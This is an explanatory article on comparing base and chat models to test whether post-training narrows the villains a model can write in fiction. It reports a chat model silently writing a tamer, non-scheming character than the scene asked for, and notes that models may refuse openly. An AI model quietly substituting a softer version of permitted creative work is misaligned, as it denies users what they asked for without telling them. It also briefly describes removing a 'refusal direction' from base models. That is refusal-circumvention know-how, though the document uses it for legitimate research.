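# Comparing base models and chat models to measure lost character range in fiction

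## What the comparison is for

A chat model, the kind of language model behind ChatGPT and Claude, starts as a base model, which is a network trained to predict text. The developer then trains it further until it answers as an assistant. Because both versions come from the same network, comparing them can show what the assistant training changed. For fiction, researchers can give both models the same story opening and examine what each writes next, to find out whether assistant training reduces the variety of characters a model can portray, especially villains.

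*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of villain role-play, illustrates the complaint behind the comparison. It gave chat models a scene between two fantasy villains. Maeve is a queen who works by charm and deceit, and Erawan is a suspicious, strategic king whose tower she wants to enter. Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, turned the scene into a shouting match in which Maeve called Erawan an arrogant fool and he answered with physical threats. The characters were openly hostile but did almost no scheming.

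GLM-4.6, a Chinese chat model, wrote the same scene as a tense battle of wits. Yi and colleagues suspect that safety training caused the difference, probably by penalising deceptive language more heavily than plain aggression. They may be right, but the two models differ in training text, size and much else, and the study included no base models, so the cause could lie almost anywhere in how the models were made.

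### Three explanations for a weak villain

A chat model may be able to write the scheming queen but have learned not to. We can call this the unwilling case, where "unwilling" describes a trained tendency and doesn't imply that the model wants anything. The model may refuse openly, or it may accept the task and write a tamer character without saying so. Either way, it can still write the scheming queen, and a different prompt might get it to do so.

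Post-training, all the training that turns a base model into a chat model, may instead have narrowed what the model can write. In that case, called lost range, prompts bring the queen back very rarely or never. This could happen even if nobody aimed at villains, because rewarding clear, agreeable, well-organised answers over a very large number of examples could also remove evasive and double-edged dialogue.

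A chat model may write manipulative characters badly because its base model never had the skill. Manipulation is hard to write, since the writer has to keep track of what each character knows and wants, and what one wants another to believe. If the base model could not do this, safety training did not take the skill away from the chat model.

The remedy depends on why a chat model doesn't write certain characters. If it can write them but avoids doing so, better prompting may be enough. If post-training removed the ability, the remedy is different post-training or drafting with the base model. If the base model never had the ability, a stronger one is needed. A model might also have lost the ability to write some subtler villains while avoiding others it can still write.

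*LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) makes part of this distinction measurable by scoring, from 0 to 1, how strongly a response expresses a given persona. The score can be low under a default assistant prompt but high when the prompt explicitly asks for the persona. The paper's method aims to keep it low in both cases, so developers can deliberately try to move a persona from the unwilling case towards something like lost range. But a score that stays low under every prompt doesn't show whether training removed the persona or the model never had it, so telling these apart requires testing the base model too.

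### How a text predictor comes to have many voices

Pretraining works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network reads the start of a document and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the token that did come next. The probability of a whole document is the product of these token probabilities, and pretraining raises that product across the entire collection of documents. To generate text, software draws the next token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

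That objective does not favour kind people or good prose. The training text comes from a very large number of writers, and the best prediction of the next word depends on who is writing and about whom. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which completed a very short story about an office. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior post. David has secretly wanted the same post for months and gives her a lukewarm reference that leaves her chances slim. A predictor needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda does not know to continue such a passage well. The betrayal is also quiet, which makes it much closer to Maeve's profile than the shouting match was.

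The "simulator" view of language models, which dates from at least 2022, holds that a base model resembles a general rule for continuing text. The rule can produce an honest character, a liar and the narrator who describes them both, without being any of them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) hypothesizes that pretraining teaches models to simulate the personas in their data. Its reasoning is that a speaker's traits, values and style persist across documents, so inferring them makes the speaker's text easier to predict.

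A base model has no assistant role to step out of before writing a villain, so it tends to write one when a villain is the likeliest thing to come next. It also predicts likely text, which is often mediocre. If an opening reads like an amateur's forum post, a good predictor will continue it at the same level. A poor villain from a single prompt is therefore weak evidence about what the base model could write from another.

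The view is less certain for finished assistants. Marks and colleagues are unsure how fully it explains assistants' behaviour, and a shorter statement of the idea, Anthropic's *persona selection model*, also raises the concern that longer and more intensive post-training could make future models less persona-like. The comparison doesn't depend on resolving this uncertainty, because it needs only a base model that continues stories in more than one voice, which anyone with access to the model can check.

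### What the stages of post-training do

Developers do post-training differently, but three stages are common. The OLMo 3 models, an openly released family from the Allen Institute for AI, went through all three. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports how much data was used for the 7-billion-parameter version. Its base model was pretrained on about 6 trillion tokens, then trained on another 100 billion.

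Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. The model still learns by predicting tokens, but now from example answers. The last SFT round for the OLMo 3 chat model used about 2.2 million of them, some written by older chat models, including GPT-4. A model that imitates such answers may well pick up the older models' habits in fiction as well as their conversational manner.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the model as it was before this stage. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes this as turning preference learning into an ordinary statistical fitting problem, with no explicit reinforcement learning. OLMo 3's chat model used about 260,000 pairs. Training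 makes whatever the judges of those pairs disliked less likely, so if they disliked cruelty on the page, the model gets worse at portraying villains. Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, found a wider gap between moral and immoral characters after DPO than after SFT alone, though they had no base model for comparison.

In the third stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the method, trains the model to maximise the average of v(x, y) − β·KL, where v is the checker's score for answer y to prompt x, KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. A program can't check a fictional villain for correctness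 in this way, so RLVR presumably affects fiction through the side effects of training on other tasks. The KL penalty doesn't restore character voices lost in earlier stages. If the reference is the model produced by DPO, the penalty keeps the new model close to one that may already have lost them.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at some point in training. When developers release a checkpoint from each stage, researchers can see at which stage a change in the stories appears. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the model family, divides base training itself into pretraining, midtraining and an extension to longer texts.

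Chat training may remove a model's ability to write villains or only suppress it. There is evidence for both, though none of it comes from stories. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied a trait they label Evil in OLMo 3. They had the model write under one prompt that called for the trait and another that called for its opposite, averaged the network's internal activity over each set of outputs, and subtracted one average from the other. Adding the resulting direction, called a "persona vector", to the network's activity while the model writes pushes the text towards the trait. They could extract such a vector after only 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors taken from the unfinished base model still worked on the finished chat model, and the trait was suppressed mostly during DPO.

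That favours unwillingness over loss, since something the base model learned about evil characters remains and can be amplified. But the test asked for short answers to everyday questions. In the example Evil response to finding a neighbour's wallet, the model advises keeping the cash and returning the wallet empty. A model that researchers can push into such blunt malice may still have lost the ability to keep a scheming character going for two pages.

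Older evidence suggests that the loss is real. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested chat models made with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this earlier method, a second model learns to predict human ratings, and the chat model is then trained to score well with it. The chat models predicted text worse than their own base models across nine collections, including conversations of the kind that assistants train on. The gap remained after both kinds of model were trained further on those collections. If a model's many voices come from predicting many writers, a model that predicts worse plausibly has fewer voices. But the models were versions of Llama 2 and an early OLMo, and a score averaged over web pages, scientific papers and news cannot show whether any characters were lost, or which ones.

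### What counts as range

Character range is the variety of characters, including morally bad ones, that a model can portray convincingly. A portrayal is convincing when the character's words and actions match the traits and motives given in the prompt. Variety has to be judged across many stories, because a model whose poisoners, blackmailers and usurpers all sneer in the same way has a narrow range, even if any one of them would be convincing on its own. The definition says "can" because a model may be able to portray villains other than the one it produces by default.

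A model's range of characters is separate from the quality of its writing. One model might produce polished paragraphs about the same remorseful thief every time, while another produces clumsy ones about a dozen crooks whom a reader could easily tell apart. The second model has the greater range, though most readers would probably prefer the first one's writing.

Refusals also need to be counted separately. Claude Opus 4.1 accepted the scene with Maeve but wrote her as a different woman, so a model that never refuses can still have a very narrow range. Yi and colleagues told each model that it was an expert actor, partly to separate weak role-play from refusal to engage with dark material. The instruction probably reduces open refusals, but a model could still play the part and leave out the deceit.

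### Why the base model is the baseline

Chat models could instead be compared with human fiction, which is a better baseline for judging how good the stories are. But it is a flawed test of post-training, because a chat model can fall short of human authors because of its size, its pretraining text or its post-training, and the gap looks the same in each case. Comparing one company's chat model with another's has the problem already seen with GLM-4.6.

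A matched pair, a base model and the chat model made from it, holds most of this fixed. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared how four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continued human short stories. All four share their architecture, size, pretraining and tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens). *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the same logic and also fixes the opening text, the type of writing and the length of the output. The remaining difference is the effect of post-training, except that chat models normally receive text inside a chat format and base models receive it without one. Li and colleagues therefore treat the step from base model to SFT as a combined change in format and training.

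The base model is a starting point for the comparison, not a standard for good or human-like fiction. When Li and colleagues had the OLMo base model continue stories from *The New Yorker*, about 47% of its sentences carried emotions that their classifier grouped as conflict, against roughly 20% in the human originals. Its style also varied from story to story about six times as much as the human authors' did. They suspect that emotionally charged genres are over-represented in web text. A chat model could therefore lose much of the base model's conflict and end up closer to human writing. Li and colleagues make no claim about the quality of the stories, and a drop from the base model's level is not a fault in itself, so it helps to include human continuations as a separate reference.

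### The comparison in outline

Suppose the test uses this invented opening, or story prefix:

> Mrs Aldous had kept the boarding house for eleven years, and in that time three of her lodgers had changed their wills. When Mr Peake came down to breakfast with a letter from his sister, she poured his tea before she asked about it.

The researcher collects twenty continuations of the same story from the base model and twenty from the chat model. Readers who do not know which model wrote each one then mark whether Mrs Aldous manipulates Mr Peake, how she does it, and whether the story holds together.

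Suppose nine of the base model's twenty continuations stray from the story, drifting into a description of the town or inventing a wife for Mr Peake. In six others, Mrs Aldous manipulates him. In one of these, she remarks that his sister's letters always seem to leave him tired, and offers to look after them until he feels stronger. In another, she lets him overhear her defending the sister a little too weakly. The chat model's twenty continuations are all coherent. In most of them, Mrs Aldous feels a pang of conscience and urges him to write home. In two she snatches the letter and snarls, and in one she schemes.

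The base model can write schemers from this prefix, and the chat model does so far less often. This comparison doesn't show whether the chat model has lost most of that range or still has it and rarely uses it, so the researcher's next step is to ask it directly for a landlady who isolates her lodger through kindness. If the base model had produced no schemers in twenty attempts, the chat model's one schemer would not be evidence of loss, and the researcher would have to try other openings or a stronger base model before attributing any loss to post-training.

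## Choosing a base model and a chat model that can be compared

A difference in how two models write Mrs Aldous can be attributed to post-training only if one model was trained from the other. Suppose a researcher compares a Llama base model with a Qwen chat model, and the Qwen model writes fewer schemers. Post-training may be the reason, but Qwen's pretraining text may also have contained fewer crime novels, or the Qwen model may be smaller and lose track of what Mr Peake knows about his sister. The models may also differ in architecture, the design that determines how each one processes text, and one design may handle a long opening better. Their tokenizers differ too, so a limit of 500 tokens allows each model a different number of words, and their probabilities for individual tokens can't be compared directly.

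A matched pair removes these differences, no matter who did the post-training. For example, outside researchers made Vicuna, an early chat model, from Meta's LLaMA 1, so the two models are a matched pair.

Model names don't reliably show which base model a chat model was trained from. The base model that Li and colleagues used is Olmo-3-1125-32B, and the final chat model is Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct. The two belong to the same line of training despite their different version numbers. *Olmo 3* points out that the developer of Qwen 3 32B never released its base model. A researcher who paired Qwen 3 32B with the Qwen2.5 32B base would be comparing models from two different generations. Researchers can check the model card, the page that a developer publishes with a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the network), which usually names the model from which training started.

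### Families that researchers have used

The 32-billion-parameter Olmo line has a checkpoint for the base model and one after each of SFT, DPO and RLVR. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) also released the training data, the code and the checkpoints saved during each stage. A 7-billion-parameter version takes less compute to run. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the previous generation, which comes in three sizes from 7 to 32 billion parameters and has thousands of intermediate checkpoints, so a researcher can also test whether a result holds across sizes and generations.

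Several teams have post-trained the Llama 3.1 base, so it suits the different question of whether one team's recipe caused the loss. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares this base with four chat models made from it, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Meta trained one of the four with SFT, DPO and rejection sampling, in which the developer generates several answers to a prompt and trains on the best. The other three are Tulu 3 models, taken after SFT, after DPO and after the full recipe. The tasks were random numbers, simple games and poems, but the design would work equally well for villains. If the scheming landlady disappears from the stories of both Meta's model and the Tulu model, a quirk of one company's data is a less likely explanation. If she disappears from only one model's stories, the researcher can look for what that recipe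 did differently.

For Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, Li and colleagues compared only the base model and the finished chat model. These comparisons show whether a change seen in Olmo also occurs in these models, and in which direction, but they can't show which stage of post-training caused it.

### What the checkpoints in between add

Suppose the Olmo base model writes a scheming Mrs Aldous in 30 of 100 continuations, the SFT model in 26, the DPO model in 8 and the final model in 7. Most of the drop occurs at DPO, so the researcher would look first at the preference pairs, perhaps to see whether the rejected answers were more often the cruel ones. Comparing only the base and final models would show the drop from 30 to 7, but not the stage at which most of it occurred.

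Finding the training stage where a drop occurs doesn't fully explain the drop. DPO starts from the SFT model, so the same preference pairs might have had a different effect on another SFT model. Li and colleagues say that finding the cause would take controlled changes to the training data, which they could not make.

Someone with enough computing power could make such changes to the smaller Olmo model. *WildTrace* (2026), a paper about detecting which texts a model trained on, reran post-training at 7 billion parameters using Ai2's published data. SFT started from the base model, DPO from Ai2's SFT checkpoint, and reinforcement learning from Ai2's DPO checkpoint. A researcher studying villains could repeat the DPO run after removing every pair in which the judges had rejected the darker answer. If the resulting model wrote schemers again, those pairs would be the likely cause of their loss.

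Ai2 also released 7-billion-parameter models called RL-Zero, which were trained from the base model with RLVR alone, without SFT or DPO. Comparing one of these with the base model would show whether training on mathematics or code by itself narrows the fiction a model writes. This is hard to tell from models trained in the usual sequence, because SFT and DPO may remove most of the variety before reinforcement learning begins.

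### Instruction data in the base model's training

A base model is less useful as a baseline the more its own training has already pushed it towards an assistant's manner. The developer Arcee AI wrote in *Trinity Large*, the announcement of its largest model, that most "base" releases were trained on some instruction data, which consists of example requests with good answers, the same material used in SFT.

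Olmo 3 is a well-documented case. Its midtraining data, used after the main pretraining stage, included examples from the Tulu 3 SFT set, a large older collection of instructions called Flan, and step-by-step reasoning written by other chat models. Ai2 tested one version of the data mixture with and without the instructions and reasoning. Including them raised the base model's average score on Ai2's benchmarks from 48.8 to 50.7 and improved results in every group of tasks. Other developers have the same incentive to include such data, so the practice is unlikely to go away.

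The base model in Li and colleagues' story comparison had therefore already had some assistant training. If that training had made villains rarer in its stories, the gap between the base and chat models would understate the effect of assistant-style data. The training can't have removed all variety, because the base model's style still varied far more than that of human authors.

If a base model doesn't behave like an assistant when given a chat template, the markers that separate user and assistant turns, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't learned to follow instructions. While developing Olmo 3, Ai2 found that a model midtrained with special chat markers printed them in its answers. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring software could no longer read the answers. Ai2 then removed the markers and separated the turns with blank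 lines. A base model trained this way may have learned to follow instructions without ever seeing a chat template.

A better test is to give the model only a request, such as "Write a letter declining a wedding invitation". A base model trained on little instruction data will often add more requests or treat the line as part of a web page. One that writes a tidy letter and stops has probably seen a lot of instruction data. If the developer has released a checkpoint from before midtraining, the researcher can also give it the same story openings as the finished base model. If both produce about as many schemers, the instruction data hardly matters for this purpose. A difference would be harder to interpret, because Olmo's midtraining also added a lot of mathematics and code and kept only higher-quality web pages.

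#### A release advertised as free of instruction data

Arcee AI promotes its Trinity-Large-TrueBase checkpoint as a base model free of instruction data. The model has about 400 billion parameters, of which about 13 billion are active for any one token. Arcee saved the checkpoint after 10 trillion tokens, before adding any instruction data and before annealing, the gradual reduction of the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) near the end of a run. VentureBeat reported that developers typically introduce instruction data in the later phases of pretraining.

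A difference between TrueBase and one of Arcee's chat models could come from post-training or from late pretraining, though. The finished base, Trinity-Large-Base, had another 7 trillion tokens of training, annealing and an extension to longer texts. Running all three models makes more sense, because the difference between TrueBase and the finished base reflects late pretraining, and the difference between the finished base and the chat model reflects post-training. The story opening and its continuation must together fit within 8,192 tokens, the limit Arcee AI gives for TrueBase.

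A developer can include instruction data in pretraining and still truthfully describe a base model as coming before instruction tuning. The model card for *Trinity-Large-Base*, for example, places the model "prior to any instruction tuning", which is true, but lists only the TrueBase variant as having no instruction data.

### Chatbot text and filtered text

Developers add instruction data on purpose, but chatbot text can also enter a base model's training data by accident, because people have been posting ChatGPT's answers online since November 2022 and web collections include them. This text may include chatbot fiction, in which thieves reform and characters learn lessons. Researchers can check for its influence by searching the base model's continuations for stock assistant phrases and for notes to the reader about the story. They can also add an older base model, such as LLaMA 1, whose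 web text predates ChatGPT. Older models are weaker writers, so their failures are hard to interpret, but if one of them writes a convincing villain, chatbot text can't have contributed much.

A base model trained without instruction data can still have learned part of its prose from other models, because many developers now also pretrain on text that models have written or rephrased. Trinity's developers generated over 8 trillion tokens of such text for a 17-trillion-token dataset. TrueBase was trained on the first 10 trillion tokens, leaving only 7 trillion for the later phases. If the developers used all the generated text, at least 1 trillion tokens of it must have gone into TrueBase.

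Comparing a matched pair can't detect character range lost through filtering of the pretraining data. According to a commenter who quoted Google's report on Gemma 2, Google filtered that model's pretraining text to remove "unwanted or unsafe utterances". If the filter removed much of the menace and cruelty in fiction, both the base model and the chat model would write weak villains. The comparison would then show no loss from post-training, and a researcher might blame the model's size or writing ability instead of the filter. The first check is to read the developer's account of its data. It also helps to run an unfiltered base model of similar size, though unrelated models differ in other ways too.

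### Base models that refuse

Base models sometimes refuse harmful requests, though researchers commonly assumed that refusal comes only from chat training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to the chat model made from each. They counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests.

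In two of the three models, Qwen and Gemma, chat training seems to have strengthened an existing tendency to refuse. Kissane and colleagues extracted a "refusal direction" from harmful and harmless requests by the same subtraction that gives a persona vector. When they removed this direction from the two base models, the refusals almost disappeared. The LLaMA 1 base model still refused after the same change. Its refusals were also short and blunt, while those of its chat version, Vicuna, were long and moralising.

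LLaMA 1's web text predates ChatGPT, so copied chatbot refusals can't easily explain its behaviour. A later test by a commenter suggests that the role described in the prompt does. Pythia 12B, an older base model with openly documented training data, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers as user and assistant. It refused all of them when the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite assistant, although many of these refusals were claims not to understand. Other commenters noted that assistants in ordinary writing often refuse harmful orders, and that a base model would probably write a "henchman" with fewer scruples.

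These prompts all put the model in the role of an assistant, which a story about a poisoner doesn't do, so the 48% doesn't estimate how often a base model would break off such a story. Kissane and colleagues also warn against relying on the exact rates, because small edits to a prompt can change a base model's output a lot. The researcher needs to count refusals in the base model's story continuations and read a sample by hand, since a list of stock phrases will miss a narrator who stops to condemn the poisoning. If the base model does refuse, only the increase in the chat model counts as an effect of post-training.

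### Chat models that papers call "base"

In some papers, "base model" means whatever model the training started from, even if it was already a chat model. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a small Llama model to match the spread of human answers to opinion surveys and to questions from the game show *Family Feud*. The results compare the trained model with a "base model" that is actually Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a chat model.

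The label makes sense for Jo's purpose, which was to measure the effect of the new training, but it could mislead someone looking for evidence about fiction. Jo reports that the model trained on *Family Feud* lost creative ability. This is a finding about what narrow further training does to an assistant, though a reader could easily take it as one about what assistant training does to a base model.

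Readers can avoid this mistake by checking the exact model name in the methods section. "Instruct", "Chat" or "it" (for "instruction-tuned") at the end of the name marks a chat model. A model without one of these suffixes may still be a chat model, as Qwen 3 32B is.

### Which base models are available

In late 2026 researchers can choose from a fair number of open base models, and several developers release earlier checkpoints as well as the final base. In August, Ant Group released base versions of its two Ling-3.0 models, which have 7.9 billion and 124 billion parameters, shortly after the chat versions (智东西, *开发者要基座模型，蚂蚁真给了！6大训练关键节点同步开源*, 2026). Each comes with checkpoints from after pretraining and after midtraining, and a final base that Ant made by averaging several checkpoints. The European Open Source AI Index (2026) also links to separate base and chat weights for Mistral AI's much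 larger Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters.

Two newer releases are base models that don't yet have matching chat models. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, presents five small models with intermediate checkpoints. The largest has 2.7 billion parameters, which may be too few to keep a manipulative character consistent for long. Prelude 9B, from the European consortium OpenEuroLLM, followed in early December. Faisal (2026) notes in *Europe's OpenEuroLLM Releases Prelude 9B, Its First Fully Open AI Model* that it includes checkpoints from before and after annealing. Faisal describes the training data as public, but GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) reports that the data for the final phase has not been released yet. Developers usually add instruction data in the final phases, so outsiders can't yet check whether Prelude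 was trained on it.

| Family | Base checkpoints | Chat checkpoints | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 and 3.1, 32B | Final base and all earlier stages | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Instruction data in midtraining |
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | Final base | Meta's chat model; Tulu 3 after SFT, after DPO and in full | Pretraining data not public |
| Qwen2.5 32B, Gemma 3 12B | Final base | Final chat model | Can't show the stage of a change |
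| Trinity Large, 400B | TrueBase and final base | Preview (light post-training) and Thinking (reasoning model) | TrueBase is not the direct parent of the chat models |
| Ling-3.0, 7.9B and 124B | After pretraining, after midtraining, final base | Final chat models | Can't separate SFT from later stages |

The Olmo 32B line is the best choice for a first study of villains because it is the only one here that lets a researcher follow a change through every training stage in a model large enough to write a coherent story. Llama 3.1 is a good second family because its two sets of chat models can show whether the result depends on the post-training recipe. Trinity's Preview model needs more caution because Arcee AI describes its post-training as particularly light and recommends it for storytelling and role-play. Finding no loss in that model would not mean that heavier post-training is harmless.

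#### Closed models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't release the base versions of their leading chat models. Marks and colleagues could show a story from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because they work at Anthropic, but outsiders can't repeat the exercise with Maeve and Erawan.

With the chat model alone, an outsider can still establish the unwilling case by finding a prompt under which Claude Opus 4.1 writes a subtle Maeve. If every prompt fails, the outsider would need the base model to tell whether the range was lost or the network never had it. An open base model can't replace Claude's, because the comparison would again be between unrelated models. Losses in Olmo or Llama make a loss in Claude more plausible, but they don't show how large it is or at what stage it happened. Anthropic could find out by running the same story openings on its own checkpoints.

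## Framing the prompt so that the base model continues a story

A chat model given the line "Write a story about a cruel king" will usually write the story. A base model continues the document in which that line most probably appeared. On the web the line might belong to a list of writing exercises, so the base model may add another, such as "Write a story about a dragon who is afraid of fire". It may write a forum thread in which a student asks for help with homework. If the line looks like part of a chatbot log, the base model may write a reply in the chatbot's style. None of these continuations shows whether the base model can write a cruel king.

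Adding a few characters to a prompt can change what kind of document a base model continues. QSTN's *Guide* to base models, written for researchers who run surveys on language models, shows this with a very small base model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base. The prompt asked how the reader would like to spend a quiet afternoon and listed four lettered options. The model continued by describing what percentage of people chose each option. When the same prompt ended with "Answer: (", the model wrote "A".

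Bare requests sometimes work. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) gave the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B requests such as "Write a story about a teacher". To reduce repetition and broken output, they used contrastive search, which penalises candidate tokens that make the text too similar to what came before. They left out GPT-2, a much older model, because it often failed to write anything coherent. Recent base models probably handle such requests better partly because their training included instruction data.

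The framing is everything in the prompt, besides the story content, that indicates what kind of text this is. It has to make a story the most likely continuation, ideally without determining what sort of man the king is.

### A raw story prefix

The simplest prompt is the opening of the story and nothing else:

> King Osric had the bridge mended before the feast, so that the families of the men he had hanged would have no excuse to stay away.

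A base model may finish this story in three lines and go on to readers' comments, an author's biography or another story. A one-sentence prompt also leaves the type of document open, so the next paragraph could come from a history essay or a fantasy game manual. A longer prefix makes these mistakes less likely. Li and colleagues gave their models between 40% and 90% of each human story.

A longer prefix also determines more of the continuation. After ten pages of Osric's cruelty, even a model that tends to soften villains has a strong pattern to follow. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their prefixes anchor tone and topic, and they expect larger effects when a model writes freely. The single sentence above already supplies a medieval setting, dry irony and a king who hangs people, but it leaves open whether he enjoys the feast, regrets the hangings or plans more of them.

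A stray space at the end of the prompt can spoil this framing. Many tokenizers attach the space between two words to the second word, so a prompt that ends with a space gives the model a token sequence that was rare in its training data. The prompt should end directly after the full stop.

### A title, an author and a chapter heading

A heading can mark the text as published fiction:

> THE KING'S BRIDGE
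>
> by Edith Marlowe
>
> Chapter Nine

If the prompt stops there, the model may write a table of contents, a copyright page or a review of the book. Adding the sentence about Osric below the heading makes the model more likely to continue with the story itself. The heading may also improve the prose.

Each line of the heading can bias the king's character. The title "The King's Repentance" would give away the moral outcome before the story began. Naming a famous crime writer as the author makes a murder more likely and may lead the model to reproduce memorised passages. An invented name avoids the memorised passages but can still suggest a period or a genre. The chapter number also has an effect, since the model is more likely to write description in a first chapter and punishment or forgiveness in a last one.

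### An anthology or a script

An anthology heading places the story among others of its kind:

> From *Nine Tales of Bad Rulers*
>
> 4. The King's Bridge

The base model is likely to fail by writing an editor's introduction, or by writing a very short tale and then starting tale number five. The book's title also labels the king as bad, which makes him less likely to have a change of heart. The title "Nine Tales from the River Kingdoms" would keep the same structure with less moral direction.

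A script sets the scene in a different way:

> INT. GREAT HALL, NIGHT. King Osric watches the widows take their seats. He raises his cup.

If the prompt is framed as a script, the model may produce camera directions and very short speeches. Scripts also have little narration, so Osric's scheming has to appear in what he does and says. That could hide a difference between two models if one softens villains mainly by having the narrator explain their pain. Villains in film scripts may also be more likely to announce their plans, and a long exchange between two named speakers starts to look like a chat log.

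### A few example stories

A researcher can put complete stories before the one to be continued, a method known as few-shot prompting. In outline:

> Story 1. A miller waters his flour and blames the apprentice. (Full text.)
>
> Story 2. A nurse reads her patient's letters before he does. (Full text.)
>
> Story 3. King Osric had the bridge mended before the feast.

Example stories make the format very clear, but the model may copy their plots, names and endings. If the miller and the nurse in the examples both confess, Osric probably will too in the new story. Three 2,000-word examples also take up about 8,000 tokens, nearly all of the 8,192-token limit of Arcee AI's TrueBase.

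Researchers disagree about whether examples make a comparison fairer. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, avoided them because they add variation of their own. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), a study of changing a model's behaviour from inside the network, compared a base model with its chat version and suggested that example prompts in a matching format would have made the comparison cleaner. For villains, examples seem defensible if both models receive the same ones and the researcher repeats the test with several sets, including some in which the wrongdoer gets away with it.

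### An instruction in plain text

A base model can also receive an instruction as ordinary text, followed by the story:

> Continue the story below in the same style. Write only the story.
>
> King Osric had the bridge mended before the feast, so that the families of the men he had hanged would have no excuse to stay away.

A base model may continue this prompt as if it were a school worksheet, adding a pupil's dutiful answer or a further question about what the bridge symbolises.

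The instruction needs as much care as the story. "Continue this story about a cruel king" may lead the model to replace Osric's quiet malice with shouting and floggings. "Bring the story to its conclusion" calls for an ending, and many stories end by punishing or reforming the villain.

Peeperkorn and colleagues used labels instead of a command. Their prompt gave a premise after "Writing prompt:", then "The story is as follows:" and the first 20 tokens of a human-written story for that premise. They added the human opening because without it, base models often produced repetitive text or something other than a story. This framing resembles the online writing forum the premises came from, so it probably also brings in that forum's tone.

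### A chat template given to the base model

The last option is to give the base model exactly what the chat model normally receives. The prompt would contain a marker that opens the user's turn, the request to continue Osric's story, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn.

When *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* tried chat-formatted prompts on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the model produced gibberish. The paper attributes this to the base model's inability to interpret the special markers. Other base models may handle such prompts, especially if developers included chat-formatted text late in pretraining.

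If the template does work, the most likely text after an assistant's marker is whatever an assistant would write, so the base model may tell Osric's story politely and finish with a lesson about power. It may also refuse, as base models have done when prompted as assistants. Plain "User" and "Assistant" labels avoid the unfamiliar markers, but they still suggest a conversation with an assistant.

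A failure under any of these framings doesn't prove that the base model lacks the ability. In the words of the online essay *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence".

### Separating the weights from the prompt

Many comparisons give the base model a raw prefix and the chat model an instruction inside a chat template. Each model then gets the kind of prompt it handles best, but both the model and the prompt format have changed. If the chat model writes a gentler king, the cause could be its weights or the instruction and template.

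A two-by-two design separates these causes by giving both kinds of prompt to both sets of weights. Suppose a researcher collects 100 continuations of Osric's story in each condition and counts those in which he schemes against the widows:

| | Raw story prefix | Plain instruction, then prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | 30 | 22 |
| Chat weights | 18 | 7 |

The number of schemers falls by 23, from 30 with the base model on the raw prefix to 7 with the chat model on the instruction. This comparison changes both the weights and the prompt, which the full table separates. Switching from the base to the chat weights reduces the number by 12 when both models receive the raw prefix and by 15 when both receive the instruction. Adding the instruction reduces it by 8 with the base weights and by 11 with the chat weights.

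The drop of 23 can therefore be split as 12 for the weights and 11 for the prompt, or as 15 for the weights and 8 for the prompt. Neither split is more correct, so the researcher should report both. The effect of the weights is 12 or 15 depending on the prompt, and this difference of 3 is the interaction. The interaction would be large if, for example, the chat model wrote 28 schemers from the raw prefix and only 7 with the instruction. That result would mean that the model had kept nearly all of its ability to write schemers and that the instruction was suppressing it.

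For the comparison to work, both models must receive the same instruction in the same plain text. The researcher can add the chat template as a third kind of prompt for the chat weights, but many base models can't use it, so there may be no matching result for the base weights.

Running a chat model on a raw prefix is easy with open weights, because the researcher can leave out the chat template. The model may then comment on the story or stop early, and the researcher should count such outputs separately. *LLM DNA* (2025), which traces how models descend from one another, argues that prompting without the template allows a fairer comparison between chat and base models. Leaving it out improved the paper's predictions of family relationships by 1 to 3%. This suggests that templates hide some of what a chat model shares with related models, though the paper did not test fiction.

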